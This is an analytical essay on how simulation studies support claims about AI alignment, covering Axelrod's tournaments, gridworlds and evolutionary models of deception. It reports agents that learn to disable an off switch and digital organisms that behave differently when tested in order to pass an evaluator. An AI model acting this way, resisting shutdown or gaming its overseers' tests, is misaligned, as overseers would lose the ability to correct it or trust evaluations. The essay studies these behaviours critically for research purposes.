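# Simulation Studies as Evidence for Claims about AI Alignment

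## Simulations, toy models and the claims they are used to support

In a simulation study, researchers experiment on a computer model instead of the system they want to learn about, called the target system. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, the target is usually a system already in use or one that nobody has built. The computer models are far smaller and include learning programs that move around a board of at most a hundred squares, populations of abstract "models" that reproduce according to a test score, and simulated towns whose residents are chatbots.

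Scientists first used computer simulation in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and it has since spread to many other fields, including astrophysics and epidemiology. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whose account the entry discusses, observes that people mostly simulate things they can't easily study otherwise, because data are sparse or because an experiment would be impractical or wrong. Future AI systems are an extreme case. Winsberg also defines "simulation study" broadly, to include the choice of model, the code, the runs and the reasoning from the output to the world. Including that reasoning matters because people can agree on a program's output and still disagree about what it implies for real AI.

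An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individual agents follow their own rules while the researcher watches what the group does. Unlike a weather model, which uses equations of fluid motion to simulate a storm, it has no overall equation governing the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces the approach to work in the 1970s and 1980s on social segregation and cooperation. Each agent used to be a few lines of code, but agents are now often large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which choose their moves by generating text.

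Many of these simulations are toy models. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) characterises toy models as strongly idealised models that contain very few causal factors but still refer to some phenomenon in the world. Idealising can mean leaving things out (such as a pendulum's colour) or deliberately distorting them (such as treating agents as perfect reasoners). Either way, the modeller knowingly makes some assumptions that are false of the target. These simplifications make the model small enough for a person to follow from start to finish, sometimes with pencil and paper.

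### A simulation run by hand

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors score less than two cooperators. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call these payoffs the "conventional" values. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in his computer tournaments.

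In a version with ten agents, each plays the other nine for ten rounds. Some follow tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The rest always defect. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each, while two defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it loses the first round 0 to 5 and both defect in the remaining nine, so it finishes with 9 points and the defector with 14.

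With five of each, a tit-for-tat player meets four of its own kind and five defectors, and scores 4 × 30 + 5 × 9 = 165. A defector scores 5 × 14 + 4 × 10 = 110. The same sums for other starting mixes come out like this:

| Tit-for-tat players | Defectors | Score of each tit-for-tat player | Score of each defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 165 | 110 |
| 2 | 8 | 102 | 98 |
| 1 | 9 | 81 | 94 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a game. It can lead overall because it earns 30 points with each other tit-for-tat player, but a lone tit-for-tat player has no such partner. With *k* tit-for-tat players among the ten, each of them scores 21*k* + 60 and each defector scores 4*k* + 90, so defectors lead when there is one tit-for-tat player and tit-for-tat leads when there are two or more. If the game lasts seven rounds instead of ten, defectors lead 71 to 69 in the population with two tit-for-tat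 players and eight defectors, while tit-for-tat still leads in the five-and-five population with as few as four rounds. Testing only the five-and-five population over ten rounds would not have shown that the result depends on the mix of players and the number of rounds.

An evolutionary simulation adds generations. The agents are the population, and each agent's score is its fitness. Selection means that fitter agents leave more copies in the next generation. Mutation means that a copy occasionally differs at random from its parent. Suppose the program fills the ten places in the next generation by drawing parents at random, with each agent's chance proportional to its score. If five of the ten agents play tit-for-tat, the expected number in the next generation is six. If only two do, the expected number is 2.06, so tit-for-tat should grow slowly. But about one time in ten, the draws miss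 both tit-for-tat players, and the strategy disappears until a mutation brings it back.

A run is one execution of the program, and the seed is the number that fixes its random draws. Reusing a seed reproduces the run, and changing it gives different draws. A researcher who ran the two-and-eight population only once could therefore see the better-scoring strategy die out by chance and report that result in good faith. Researchers usually guard against this by repeating each setting many times. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, ran every setting of an evolutionary model with 50 different seeds. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, ran each condition 30 times when they had language models play the ten-round game with the payoffs above.

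Tit-for-tat players follow a fixed rule, whereas a reinforcement learning program changes its behaviour in response to the consequences of its actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats reinforcement learning as a framework for making a sequence of decisions whose effects are uncertain and may be delayed. At each step the learner, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely, and after many attempts the agent may behave in ways that nobody specified. The reward is only a signal in this process, and the mathematics doesn't require the agent to enjoy it.

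A gridworld is about the simplest place to train such an agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a two-dimensional grid of cells, like a chessboard, on which the agent occupies one cell and can move to any of the four cells next to it. On many of the paper's boards, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step, so shorter routes score higher.

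### Four kinds of claim

In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) objected to the common assumption that models are always built for prediction, and he listed sixteen other purposes. A shorter list is enough for alignment, because what matters is the kind of claim the simulation is meant to support.

A possibility claim is a claim that something can happen under stated assumptions. For instance, a reward for reaching a goal can favour policies that disable an agent's off switch, though no designer intended it. Leike and colleagues built a board where one cell on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time. The policy that earns the most reward takes a detour over a button that turns the interruption off.

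A mechanism claim is about why something happens. In Eicher's model, each abstract belief has two numbers, one for how well it does on an alignment test and one for its true value, and which models reproduce depends only on the test. Harmful beliefs that do well on the test can then spread through the population. The mechanism claim is that selection by an imperfect test causes this spread.

An explanation of how something could come about is easily confused with an explanation of how it actually did. Reutlinger and colleagues separate the two, and their main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two colours live on a grid and move when fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour, and they soon form blocks of a single colour. This shows that segregation can arise among people without strong prejudice. But the model contains no information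 about Chicago, so it can't establish whether segregation arose that way there.

A method claim is a claim that a training or safety method works. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained gridworld agents with a reward meant to make them neutral about how long an episode lasts. The idea is that much resistance to shutdown comes from a preference for lasting longer, so an agent without that preference lacks one source of resistance. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for neutrality and usefulness, and Cullen and colleagues concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove shutdown resistance.

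A forecast claim is about how often or how strongly something will happen in the target system. Every simulation outputs numbers, but a forecast must correctly predict something its author did not already know. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) come close to making one in *Emergence World*. They ran five simulated towns of language-model agents for 15 days. Four towns used a single underlying model each, and one used a mixture. The results ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the entire population. They use these results to argue that safety analysis of real deployments lasting weeks or months should cover the whole system of agents and surroundings instead of one model at a time. They give no rates for real deployments, and one town per condition would have given them very little data to estimate any.

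### From the model to the target system

Transfer, the step from a result in the model to a conclusion about the target system, is an argument, and it helps to write the argument out:

1. The program does what its description says.
2. The result survives reasonable changes of detail.
3. The model shares with the target whatever produces the result.

Therefore the claim holds of the target. Correctness, robustness and resemblance will serve as names for the premises.

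A simulation can be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a coding error in the ten-player game made tit-for-tat copy its partner's current move instead of the previous one. It would then defect against defectors from the start, and the lone tit-for-tat player would tie with the nine defectors at 90 points each, which looks like a believable finding. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the code computes what the modeller intended, from validation, which checks that the model represents the target well enough for the purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation, Winsberg doubts that the two can be cleanly separated, because modellers choose their equations partly for what a computer can handle. The difficulty is different in an agent-based model, where the rules in the code are the model, so a bug produces a different model that runs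 just as smoothly.

Ye and colleagues argue that robustness checks should become stricter as a claim moves from exploring a possibility, to explaining a mechanism, to advising on policy. Their experiments give some reason for strictness. When they changed the layout of the description of a player's character but kept the content the same, one language model's rate of cooperation changed by 76 percentage points and another's by 1 point.

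Running a model more times cannot establish that it resembles its target, because resemblance depends on the target as well as the model. The factors that produce the model's result must also be present in the target, and nothing else there can override them, but the two need not be alike in most respects. Physicists can often use an established theory to check this. A model of the Sun and one planet leaves out all the other planets, but Newtonian mechanics specifies how to add them and what difference they will make. Reutlinger and colleagues call models backed by a well-confirmed theory embedded, and contrast them with autonomous models like Schelling's, which have no such theory. The alignment models look autonomous, because there is not yet an established theory of trained AI systems that could be used to work out what difference the omitted factors would make.

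Possibility claims require the least from a simulation's assumptions. A single correct run with two tit-for-tat players refutes the claim that defectors always win, even if the result would vanish in a shorter game. The simulation needs to resemble real AI systems only when the claim is about what those systems can do, and even then its assumptions need only be ones that a real system could meet.

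A claim about a mechanism within the model alone requires correctness and strict robustness. The effect should disappear when the researcher removes the supposed cause and persist when other details change. The hand-run game meets the first condition, since tit-for-tat loses its lead when there are no other tit-for-tat players. Claiming that the mechanism operates in real AI also requires resemblance and some reason to think that a different cause isn't producing the same pattern there.

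For a method claim, all three premises have to hold, and the simulation has to resemble the real system in every respect that might make the method fail. An agent with four possible moves has few ways of resisting shutdown, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that can write code or talk to its operators. Bad behaviour is probably better evidence. Leike and colleagues suggest using their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to be safe in a complicated real one.

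Forecast claims need all of this and also require the model's quantities to match the target's. The philosopher Wendy Parker, cited in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, argues that detailed quantitative predictions may call for stricter standards than conclusions about how a class of systems generally behaves. To use the ten-player game to forecast which strategy will come out ahead in a real population, a modeller would have to know whether one or two in every ten players reciprocate, and roughly how many rounds they play. Even if every rule in the model were right, miscounting one player could make the forecast wrong.

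## Showing that something is possible

Showing that something is possible is the safest use of a simulation, but also the weakest. A correct run of a program works like a small proof, because the outcome follows from the rules and the starting conditions. One exception is enough to refute a claim such as "this never happens" or "this algorithm is always safe".

An exception to a general claim can be tiny, and it can sometimes be found without a computer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a robot that can disable its off switch and a human who may want to press it. If the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows, a robot that shares her goals has no reason to disable the switch. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues found an exception to the broader claim that a helpful AI always defers to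 a rational human. It arises when the robot and the human each know something the other doesn't.

In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one version only, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, ask first, or shut itself off. Both of them get the same payoff, which is 0 if the code doesn't run and otherwise as follows:

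| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best reply is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If it runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So in the best joint plan the assistant sometimes acts without asking her, although she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing. This result depends on limited communication, because always asking would again be an optimal plan if the assistant could tell her everything it had observed. Garber and colleagues chose the payoffs and probabilities themselves, so the example doesn't show how often a real assistant would face such a choice.

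### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod's tournaments are a good historical test of how much people can conclude from a simulation beyond the fact that something is possible. Around 1980 he invited people to submit programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the game worked through by hand in the previous section. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament attracted 14 entries. The second had 63 strategies, and each pair played five games of between 63 and 308 moves. The players didn't know the lengths, so they couldn't plan to defect on the last move. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which won both tournaments.

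Axelrod generalized from this in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which reports four properties that tend to make a strategy successful, including cooperating as long as the other player does and retaliating when provoked. He recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that, after seeing how robust tit-for-tat was, he worked out mathematically how reciprocity can spread among egoists from a small cluster of reciprocators and then resist mutant strategies. He invited the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton to develop the biological implications, and their collaboration led to an article in *Science*.

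Axelrod's tournaments showed that a cooperative strategy can win among players who each care only about their own score. One run is enough to show this, but not to show that tit-for-tat is generally a good strategy, which Knight and colleagues have since tested. Axelrod's final tournament code and random seed are lost, but the submitted programs survive, and the team got them working again and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. Another 31% went to an entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape endless retaliation. Borufsen's entry came third in the original tournament and might well have won with other random draws.

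Tit-for-tat usually wins as long as most of its opponents come from the original field. When Knight and colleagues added up to four outside strategies in every possible combination, it won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on how many they added. But when each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat finished behind Borufsen's entry, which came tenth. In a field of 272 strategies, computer-trained strategies took most of the top places, and the best of the 1980 entries came sixteenth.

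The original field was also unusually cooperative, with players cooperating on 75% of moves. Entrants in the second tournament knew that tit-for-tat had won the first, and many of them wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Because the first result influenced which programs were entered in the second tournament, tit-for-tat's second victory is much weaker confirmation than it looks.

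### Arnold's case against the models

The philosopher Eckhart Arnold thinks the whole research design was flawed. *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities* (Arnold, 2013) starts from the point that a simulation's results follow only from its assumptions. On its own, a simulation can therefore prove only a logical possibility, meaning that the mechanism can be described without contradiction. It can't prove a real possibility, something that could happen in the world, because the laws of nature may forbid what happens in the computer, or the necessary conditions may not exist anywhere. *How Models Fail* (Arnold, 2015) gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which is logically possible but physically impossible.

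A general lesson should at least hold when the details of the model change, and his counterexamples suggest that Axelrod's lessons don't. In one evolving population of seven strategies, raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 3.5 changes the leader from tit-for-tat to a strategy that always cooperates. In another population, adding an eleventh strategy changes the winner from tit-for-tat to permanent defection. In a field of all 26 strategies that need at most two internal states, the winner is one that defects forever once its opponent defects.

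This sensitivity would matter less if researchers could measure the payoffs and so tell which version of the model applies. Arnold reviews the attempts. The biologist Manfred Milinski studied sticklebacks, small fish that approach a predator in pairs to inspect it. He used a mirror to simulate a partner, and when the reflection hung back, the real fish stopped too. In 1987 Milinski took this as evidence for tit-for-tat. But a fish may keep going when it has company simply because each is then less likely to be eaten, and ten years later Milinski and a colleague concluded that the data couldn't settle the question. A 1997 survey of animal cooperation listed more than two dozen variants of the model and, on Arnold's reading, no successful applications.

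Axelrod's main example was the informal truces between enemy trenches in the First World War. The historian Tony Ashworth, whose research Axelrod relied on, found that truces held in only about a third of cases and didn't take hold where elite troops were stationed. The model can account for the elite troops if we assign them different payoffs, but, as Arnold says, we might as well guess directly that elite soldiers obey orders.

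He also responds to the defences that modellers offer in conversation. Some say that theorists build the models and leave the testing to others. He replies that theorists must then build models whose inputs somebody could measure, which seems right. Others say that there is no alternative to modelling. In reply he can cite Ashworth, who explained the truces from historical sources without any game theory. That reply is less useful for future AI systems, because they have left no historical records.

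Arnold thinks a possibility proof can be useful if it meets any one of three conditions. First, the result may be something that people hadn't expected or had thought impossible, as when the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny differences in starting conditions could lead to completely different outcomes. Second, an explanation may depend on whether a mechanism can produce the observed result, and have no serious rival. Gregor Mendel's account of inheritance was like this, since it yielded the 3-to-1 ratio of yellow to green peas and no other plausible account did. Third, the possibility may be a real one, which requires that researchers can find the model's starting conditions in the world and have reason to believe that its false assumptions don't much affect the outcome.

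Arnold (2014), in *What's wrong with social simulations?*, uses Schelling's segregation model as an example of a real possibility. In the model, households with mild preferences sort themselves into separate blocks. Researchers can ask families how many neighbours of their own group they would want before they would consider moving. Rough answers are enough, because the blocks form over a wide range of preferences and on boards of different shapes. The Prisoner's Dilemma model of grooming among apes, by contrast, needs a number for how many more offspring an ape has because it was groomed, and nobody knows how to measure that. Arnold adds that Schelling treated individual preference as one possible cause of segregation among several, and probably less important than organised action or economic factors.

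### Zollman's review and how-possibly explanation

Arnold first made his case in a 2008 book, *Explaining Altruism*, which Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, criticized sharply in a review. The book lists four uses of simulations: to demonstrate that something is possible, to explore potential causes, to predict and to explain. Arnold then declares that the models have failed because they don't explain. Zollman objects that many modellers only wanted to show possibilities or explore potential causes, so their models didn't fail just because they missed the most ambitious goal on the list. He is right about that, and the three conditions in Arnold's later paper look like a partial concession.

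Philosophers call an account of how something could have come about a how-possibly explanation. One reason to value such an account is that it adds a candidate explanation. Someone looking at a segregated city might well infer that the residents wanted it that way. Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise even when nobody wants it, so that inference needs more evidence, even in a city where it is true. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, argue that philosophers should use simulations for many of the same reasons they use thought experiments, and that simulations sometimes work better.

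Arnold accepts the comparison with thought experiments up to a point. He says it would be asking too much to demand full empirical testing of a thought experiment. But the classic ones bear on a dispute that matters to somebody, and he doubts that science needs another variant of the same game. His own argument, however, supports how-possibly results more than he acknowledges. Each of his counterexamples to Axelrod is a simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma with no empirical backing, and each refutes a general claim about the game. One, by Rudolf Schüßler, lets players leave a partner at any time. Cooperators still do well, because a cheat who leaves has to find a new partner in a pool made up mostly of other cheats. So cooperation doesn't always require players to be unable to leave their partners.

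On simplification, Zollman is clearly right, and Arnold's book is wrong to require that an explanatory simulation represent every known relevant cause. Many models in physics, such as those with frictionless planes and point masses, would fail this test. So would Schelling's model, which Arnold approves of, because it leaves out incomes and house prices. In 2015 Arnold proposed a better requirement, that a model may single out a few causes if researchers can tell them apart from the others in the real world. Schelling's model meets this requirement, but most Prisoner's Dilemma models don't.

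The argument about robustness is more evenly balanced, though Arnold has a slightly stronger case. Zollman observes that altruism often fails in real life (his example is driving through a city at rush hour), so a model in which it nearly always evolved would be suspect. Fragile results may reflect the fragility of cooperation itself. That could be true, but only if the model breaks down in the same circumstances as real cooperation does, and nobody has the measurements needed to check this.

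On whether the models helped empirical research, Zollman cites two laboratory studies inspired by simulations, one of them co-written by Milinski, who also studied the sticklebacks. Fields, in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, says it is simply false that the models lack empirical support, citing the work of Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who drew on ethnography, biology and psychological experiments. Arnold had already granted that newer models connect fairly well with laboratory research, but he thought the link to field research was still poor. He quoted a survey which found that Bowles and Gintis had supported a claim about punishment among foragers with a study that didn't endorse it. "Hardly any were ever applied" seems fair as a verdict on applying Axelrod-style models to particular cases in the field, but it is too harsh for the research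 that followed.

They also disagree about triviality. Arnold holds that nobody needed a tournament to learn that cooperation can last. Game theorists had known the folk theorem since the 1950s. It says that in the repeated game almost any average payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation can be stable if players punish anyone who deviates. This is a strong point against the possibility claim. But the theorem doesn't determine which program wins in a given field, so the point doesn't apply to the result Axelrod himself found amazing, that the simplest program beat all the others. Zollman complains, with some justification, that Arnold never says clearly what counts as trivial.

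### Results that were built in

Critics who call an alignment simulation trivial usually mean that its result was built in. The off-switch gridworld, where pressing a button stops anyone from interrupting the agent, is easy to criticize this way. Suppose the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 per step, and ends up with nothing if it is interrupted. The direct route takes six steps and is interrupted half the time, so it earns 44 points half the time, or 22 on average. The detour over the button adds four steps but can't be interrupted, so it earns 40. This arithmetic already shows that pressing the button is the best policy, and watching the agent do it adds nothing to what we know about which policy is best.

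Taken literally, though, the charge applies to every program and every theorem, because their results all follow from their assumptions. A result's value here depends on whether people could have predicted it. The file-deletion example has only four payoffs, yet it still surprises someone who expected deference. Garber and colleagues use the same pencil-and-paper methods to prove stranger results, such as that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer to her less.

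A more damaging version of the charge is that the modeller assumed what is in dispute. Fields, for example, otherwise defends the cooperation models but objects that every agent in them starts with the ability to cooperate or defect, so the models can't show much about how creatures become cooperators in the first place.

A simulation run adds something to the argument it illustrates when the disputed outcome isn't among the assumptions and nobody could reliably have predicted it by reasoning alone. This tends to happen when many agents interact, or when a program learns or evolves. Even the off-switch gridworld can qualify if the question is whether a particular learning program will find the detour, because the calculation above doesn't settle that. A run meant only to make the off-switch problem vivid to newcomers adds no evidence beyond the calculation.

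An accident in the laboratory of Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying programs, is a good test case. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it among 32 stories selected from 90 that researchers sent in. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises, so we can't tell from the collection how often surprises happen.

Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with high mutation rates. His programs could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he needed to keep that advantage out of the experiment. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. This should have stopped copying rates from improving, but after staying level for a while, they started to climb.

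The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves. They therefore looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else. Ofria changed the test inputs to match the ones in the normal environment. This helped, but the programs then evolved to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had an even chance of getting through the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during normal running and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

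Nobody had programmed anything to hide. The rules provided for mutation, copying and a test, and the person who wrote them expected the test to work. Lehman and colleagues warn that once people know such a result, they overestimate how predictable it was. A sharper experimenter might have foreseen the first trick, but Ofria already knew that his programs were exploiting the test when he made the first repair, and they still got past the repaired test.

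The case meets Arnold's condition about unexpected results, and it comes closer to showing a real possibility than the models of animal cooperation do. Lehman and colleagues argue that digital evolution is an instance of evolution, not just a simulation of it. The animal models use code to represent sticklebacks, which are very different from code. An AI system is software, as Ofria's digital organisms were, so a law of nature is unlikely to forbid in one what happened in the other. The remaining doubt is whether anything in the making of an AI system selects against a behaviour, as Ofria's test did, and also leaves the system a way to tell the test from ordinary use.

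## Explaining why it happens: evolutionary models of selection for deception

Charles Ofria's digital organisms got past his test, but one accident in one laboratory doesn't establish why such things happen. Eicher claims that the cause is selection by an imperfect test, and his evolutionary model lets us vary the parts of that explanation. We need to know whether this selection produces the effect and how much the result depends on the modeller's choices.

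### Beliefs with two numbers

In Eicher's program, an AI model is a collection of beliefs. A belief's true value *v* is positive if the belief is good for the world and negative if it is harmful. Its test signal *a* is positive if it makes the model look good on the alignment test. A belief counts as deceptive if *v* is negative and *a* is positive. The program does not model any intent to mislead, so "deceptive" covers honest errors that evaluators happen to like as well as deliberate tricks.

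The simplest version draws both numbers from bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation ρ (rho) between them. The program takes two independent draws, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, and sets the value *v* = *Z*₁ and the signal *a* = ρ*Z*₁ + √(1 − ρ²)*Z*₂. At ρ = 0 the signal is unrelated to the value, and at ρ = 1 the two are identical.

Each test question activates a random handful of beliefs, and a model's score on the question is the average signal of the activated beliefs it holds. A model's fitness *F* is its average score over the questions. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to *e*^(β*F*), a rule called softmax selection, where β (beta) sets how strongly fitness affects selection. If one model's fitness is 0.1 higher than another's, it is about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen at β = 1 and 4.5 times as likely at β = 15. Children copy their parents' beliefs. In versions with mutation,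 the program sometimes swaps one of a child's beliefs for a random one from a common pool.

An earlier draft, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, includes configuration files that set 300 models with 50 beliefs each, a pool of 3,000 beliefs, 100 generations, and a mutation rate of 1%. Some of these settings may differ in the final paper, so calculations that rely on them are approximate.

The model has five levels of increasing complexity. Levels 0 and 1 use the bell curves and vary ρ and β, separately and then together. Level 2 draws beliefs from three clusters instead. Level 3 adds mutation, along with questions that activate related beliefs together. At Level 4, the test and the evaluator can change during a run.

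Before any evolution happens, the expected share of deceptive beliefs in the bell-curve version is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The formula has a geometric interpretation. If each belief is a point with coordinates *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, the points form a circular cloud, so the share of beliefs inside a wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. At ρ = 0 the deceptive beliefs fill one quadrant, or 0.25 of the total. As ρ rises, a harmful belief needs a larger *Z*₂ to get a positive signal, which narrows the wedge by arcsin(ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the wedge loses 30 degrees, leaving 60 out of 360, or a share of 0.167. At ρ = 0.8 it loses about 53 degrees, leaving a share of 0.102.

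### What selection adds

At ρ = 0, the final deceptive share averaged 0.347 over Eicher's 50 runs, up from an expected 0.25. At ρ = 1 it was exactly zero, but this is not evidence about selection. Signal and value are the same number in that case, so no belief can be harmful and look good, and the formula already gives zero before the first generation.

The rise at ρ = 0 comes from selection, and a reader can nearly reproduce it by hand. Without mutation no new combinations of beliefs appear, so selection can do little more than pick out the best scorer among the 300 starting models. The average of 50 random signals has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the best of 300 such averages is usually roughly 0.4, or about 2.9 standard deviations above zero. The final scores in the simulation were between 0.39 and 0.43. In a model whose signals average 0.4, about 66% of beliefs have a positive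 signal. Half of those are harmful when ρ = 0, so about 33% of the model's beliefs are harmful and have a positive signal.

The same reasoning explains the true values. If the winner's signals average 0.4, its values should average ρ times that. At ρ = 1 the simulation gave 0.398, and at ρ = 0 it gave −0.028, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.12. In the runs that vary β, the draft sets ρ = 0.5, so the values should average 0.2, and the averages were between 0.174 and 0.227. These averages barely depend on β because stronger selection mostly changes how fast the population settles on a winner.

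In the hand calculation at ρ = 0.5, the deceptive share rises from 0.167 to about 0.20, and the simulation's averages were between 0.190 and 0.214. The test still does some good, because the total share of harmful beliefs falls from 0.50 to about 0.42. But the proportion of harmful beliefs that pass the test rises from about a third to nearly half.

The mechanism works inside the model, though it is milder than the phrase "selection for deception" suggests. Eicher calls it a "relatively trivial conclusion" that better tests leave fewer deceptive beliefs. More interestingly, he observes that even at ρ = 0.8, runs differ in how many deceptive beliefs become fixed (held by the whole population). The draft lacks an obvious control with selection switched off, since its settings for β start at 1. The formula partly makes up for this by giving the share that random drift alone would leave on average.

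### The rise from 0.1 to 0.318

At Level 2, beliefs come from three clusters: benign beliefs average 0.7 on both value and signal, neutral beliefs average 0.1 on value and 0.2 on signal, and deceptive beliefs average −0.7 on value and 0.7 on signal. When only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final deceptive share was 31.8%, which Eicher calls troubling.

The 0.1 and 0.318 figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The 0.1 is the share of beliefs drawn from one cluster, while the 0.318 is the share of all beliefs with a negative value and a positive signal, whichever cluster they came from. The clusters are wide enough to cross these boundaries. With the draft's standard deviations of 0.5 for value and 0.3 for signal, about 31% of neutral beliefs and 8% of benign ones are deceptive by the paper's definition.

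Counting those gives a starting share of 0.27 if the other two clusters split the remaining 90% equally. If the program instead rescales the draft's weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 to add up to one, the starting share is 0.30. The real increase is then between two and five percentage points, instead of the 22 that the paper's comparison implies. When half the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share was 0.553 and the corrected starting share is 0.52 or 0.55, so there may have been no increase.

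We should expect this design to produce a small effect. The benign and deceptive clusters have the same average signal, so the test can't distinguish them. Selection reduces the number of neutral beliefs but leaves the ratio of benign to deceptive beliefs about the same.

### What mutation changes

Mutation has a much larger effect on test scores. At β = 15, the average final score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it, because selection can keep accumulating high-signal beliefs as they appear. When questions also activated related beliefs together, the score reached 0.992. But in the runs with mutation, true value fell from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15.

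This is probably the paper's best illustration of the mechanism. Models' test scores rise steadily, but the models don't become more beneficial to the world. This happens because value and signal are uncorrelated within each cluster, so replacing a belief with a higher-scoring one from the same cluster doesn't increase value on average.

Eicher goes further and takes the results as a sign that even a little mutation helps evolution support deceptive beliefs. The decline in true value is weak evidence for that, because its direction depends on the mix of beliefs the modeller chose. In the draft's settings for this level, 40% of the pool is deceptive, 30% benign and 30% neutral, and the pool's average value is −0.04. Without the neutral beliefs, the average would be −0.10. The reported values lie between those two figures, as expected if selection mainly removes neutral beliefs. If the pool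 had been 50% benign and 20% deceptive, the same process would have raised the average value from 0.24 towards 0.30.

### Better evaluators

Level 4 compares a baseline, which has a fixed test and no mutation, with six modified scenarios. One uses what the paper calls dynamic testing, in which new questions target common deceptive beliefs. Another models an improving evaluator by raising the correlation between signal and value at intervals. A combined scenario includes both changes and mutation.

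For each comparison, Eicher used a permutation test, which reshuffles the scenario labels 10,000 times and counts how often chance alone produces as large a difference. Since there were 18 comparisons, he adjusted the p-values to limit false discoveries. The main results are these:

| Scenario | Measure | Change from baseline | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Test score | +0.150 | < 0.001 |
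| Correlated questions | Test score | +0.137 | < 0.001 |
| Coverage-based test | Test score | +0.005 | 0.470 |
| Dynamic testing | Test score | +0.010 | 0.104 |
| Dynamic testing | True value | −0.060 | 0.017 |
| Improving evaluator | Test score | −0.101 | < 0.001 |
| Improving evaluator | True value | +0.048 | 0.059 |
| Improving evaluator | Deceptive share | −0.044 | 0.008 |
| Combined | Test score | −0.006 | 0.554 |
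| Combined | True value | +0.122 | < 0.001 |
| Combined | Deceptive share | −0.087 | < 0.001 |

The paper's conclusion credits the combined scenario with significant improvements in all three measures, including the test score, at p < 0.001. For the score this is a mistake, as it fell very slightly and the p-value was 0.554. The abstract has it right, saying that the combination maintained the score. (There is also a small mismatch in the number of runs, which is 50 in the methods section and 53 in a figure caption. It is too small to matter here.)

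A harder problem is that some of the reported fall in deceptive share presumably comes from relabelling beliefs when ρ is raised, and Eicher's paper doesn't separate this from the part due to selection. Raising ρ during a run gives the beliefs new signals that track their values more closely. A harmful belief whose signal turns negative stops counting as deceptive, even if every model still holds it. In the bell-curve version, raising ρ from 0 to 0.8 would cut the deceptive share from 0.25 to 0.102 without changing any model.

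True value can't be changed by relabelling, so the gain of 0.122 in the combined scenario is the most solid result at this level. The direction of the gain is hardly surprising, though, because the program started selecting on something closer to true value. The result also gives no information about how to build a better evaluator, because the model assumes the improvement and calculates its effects.

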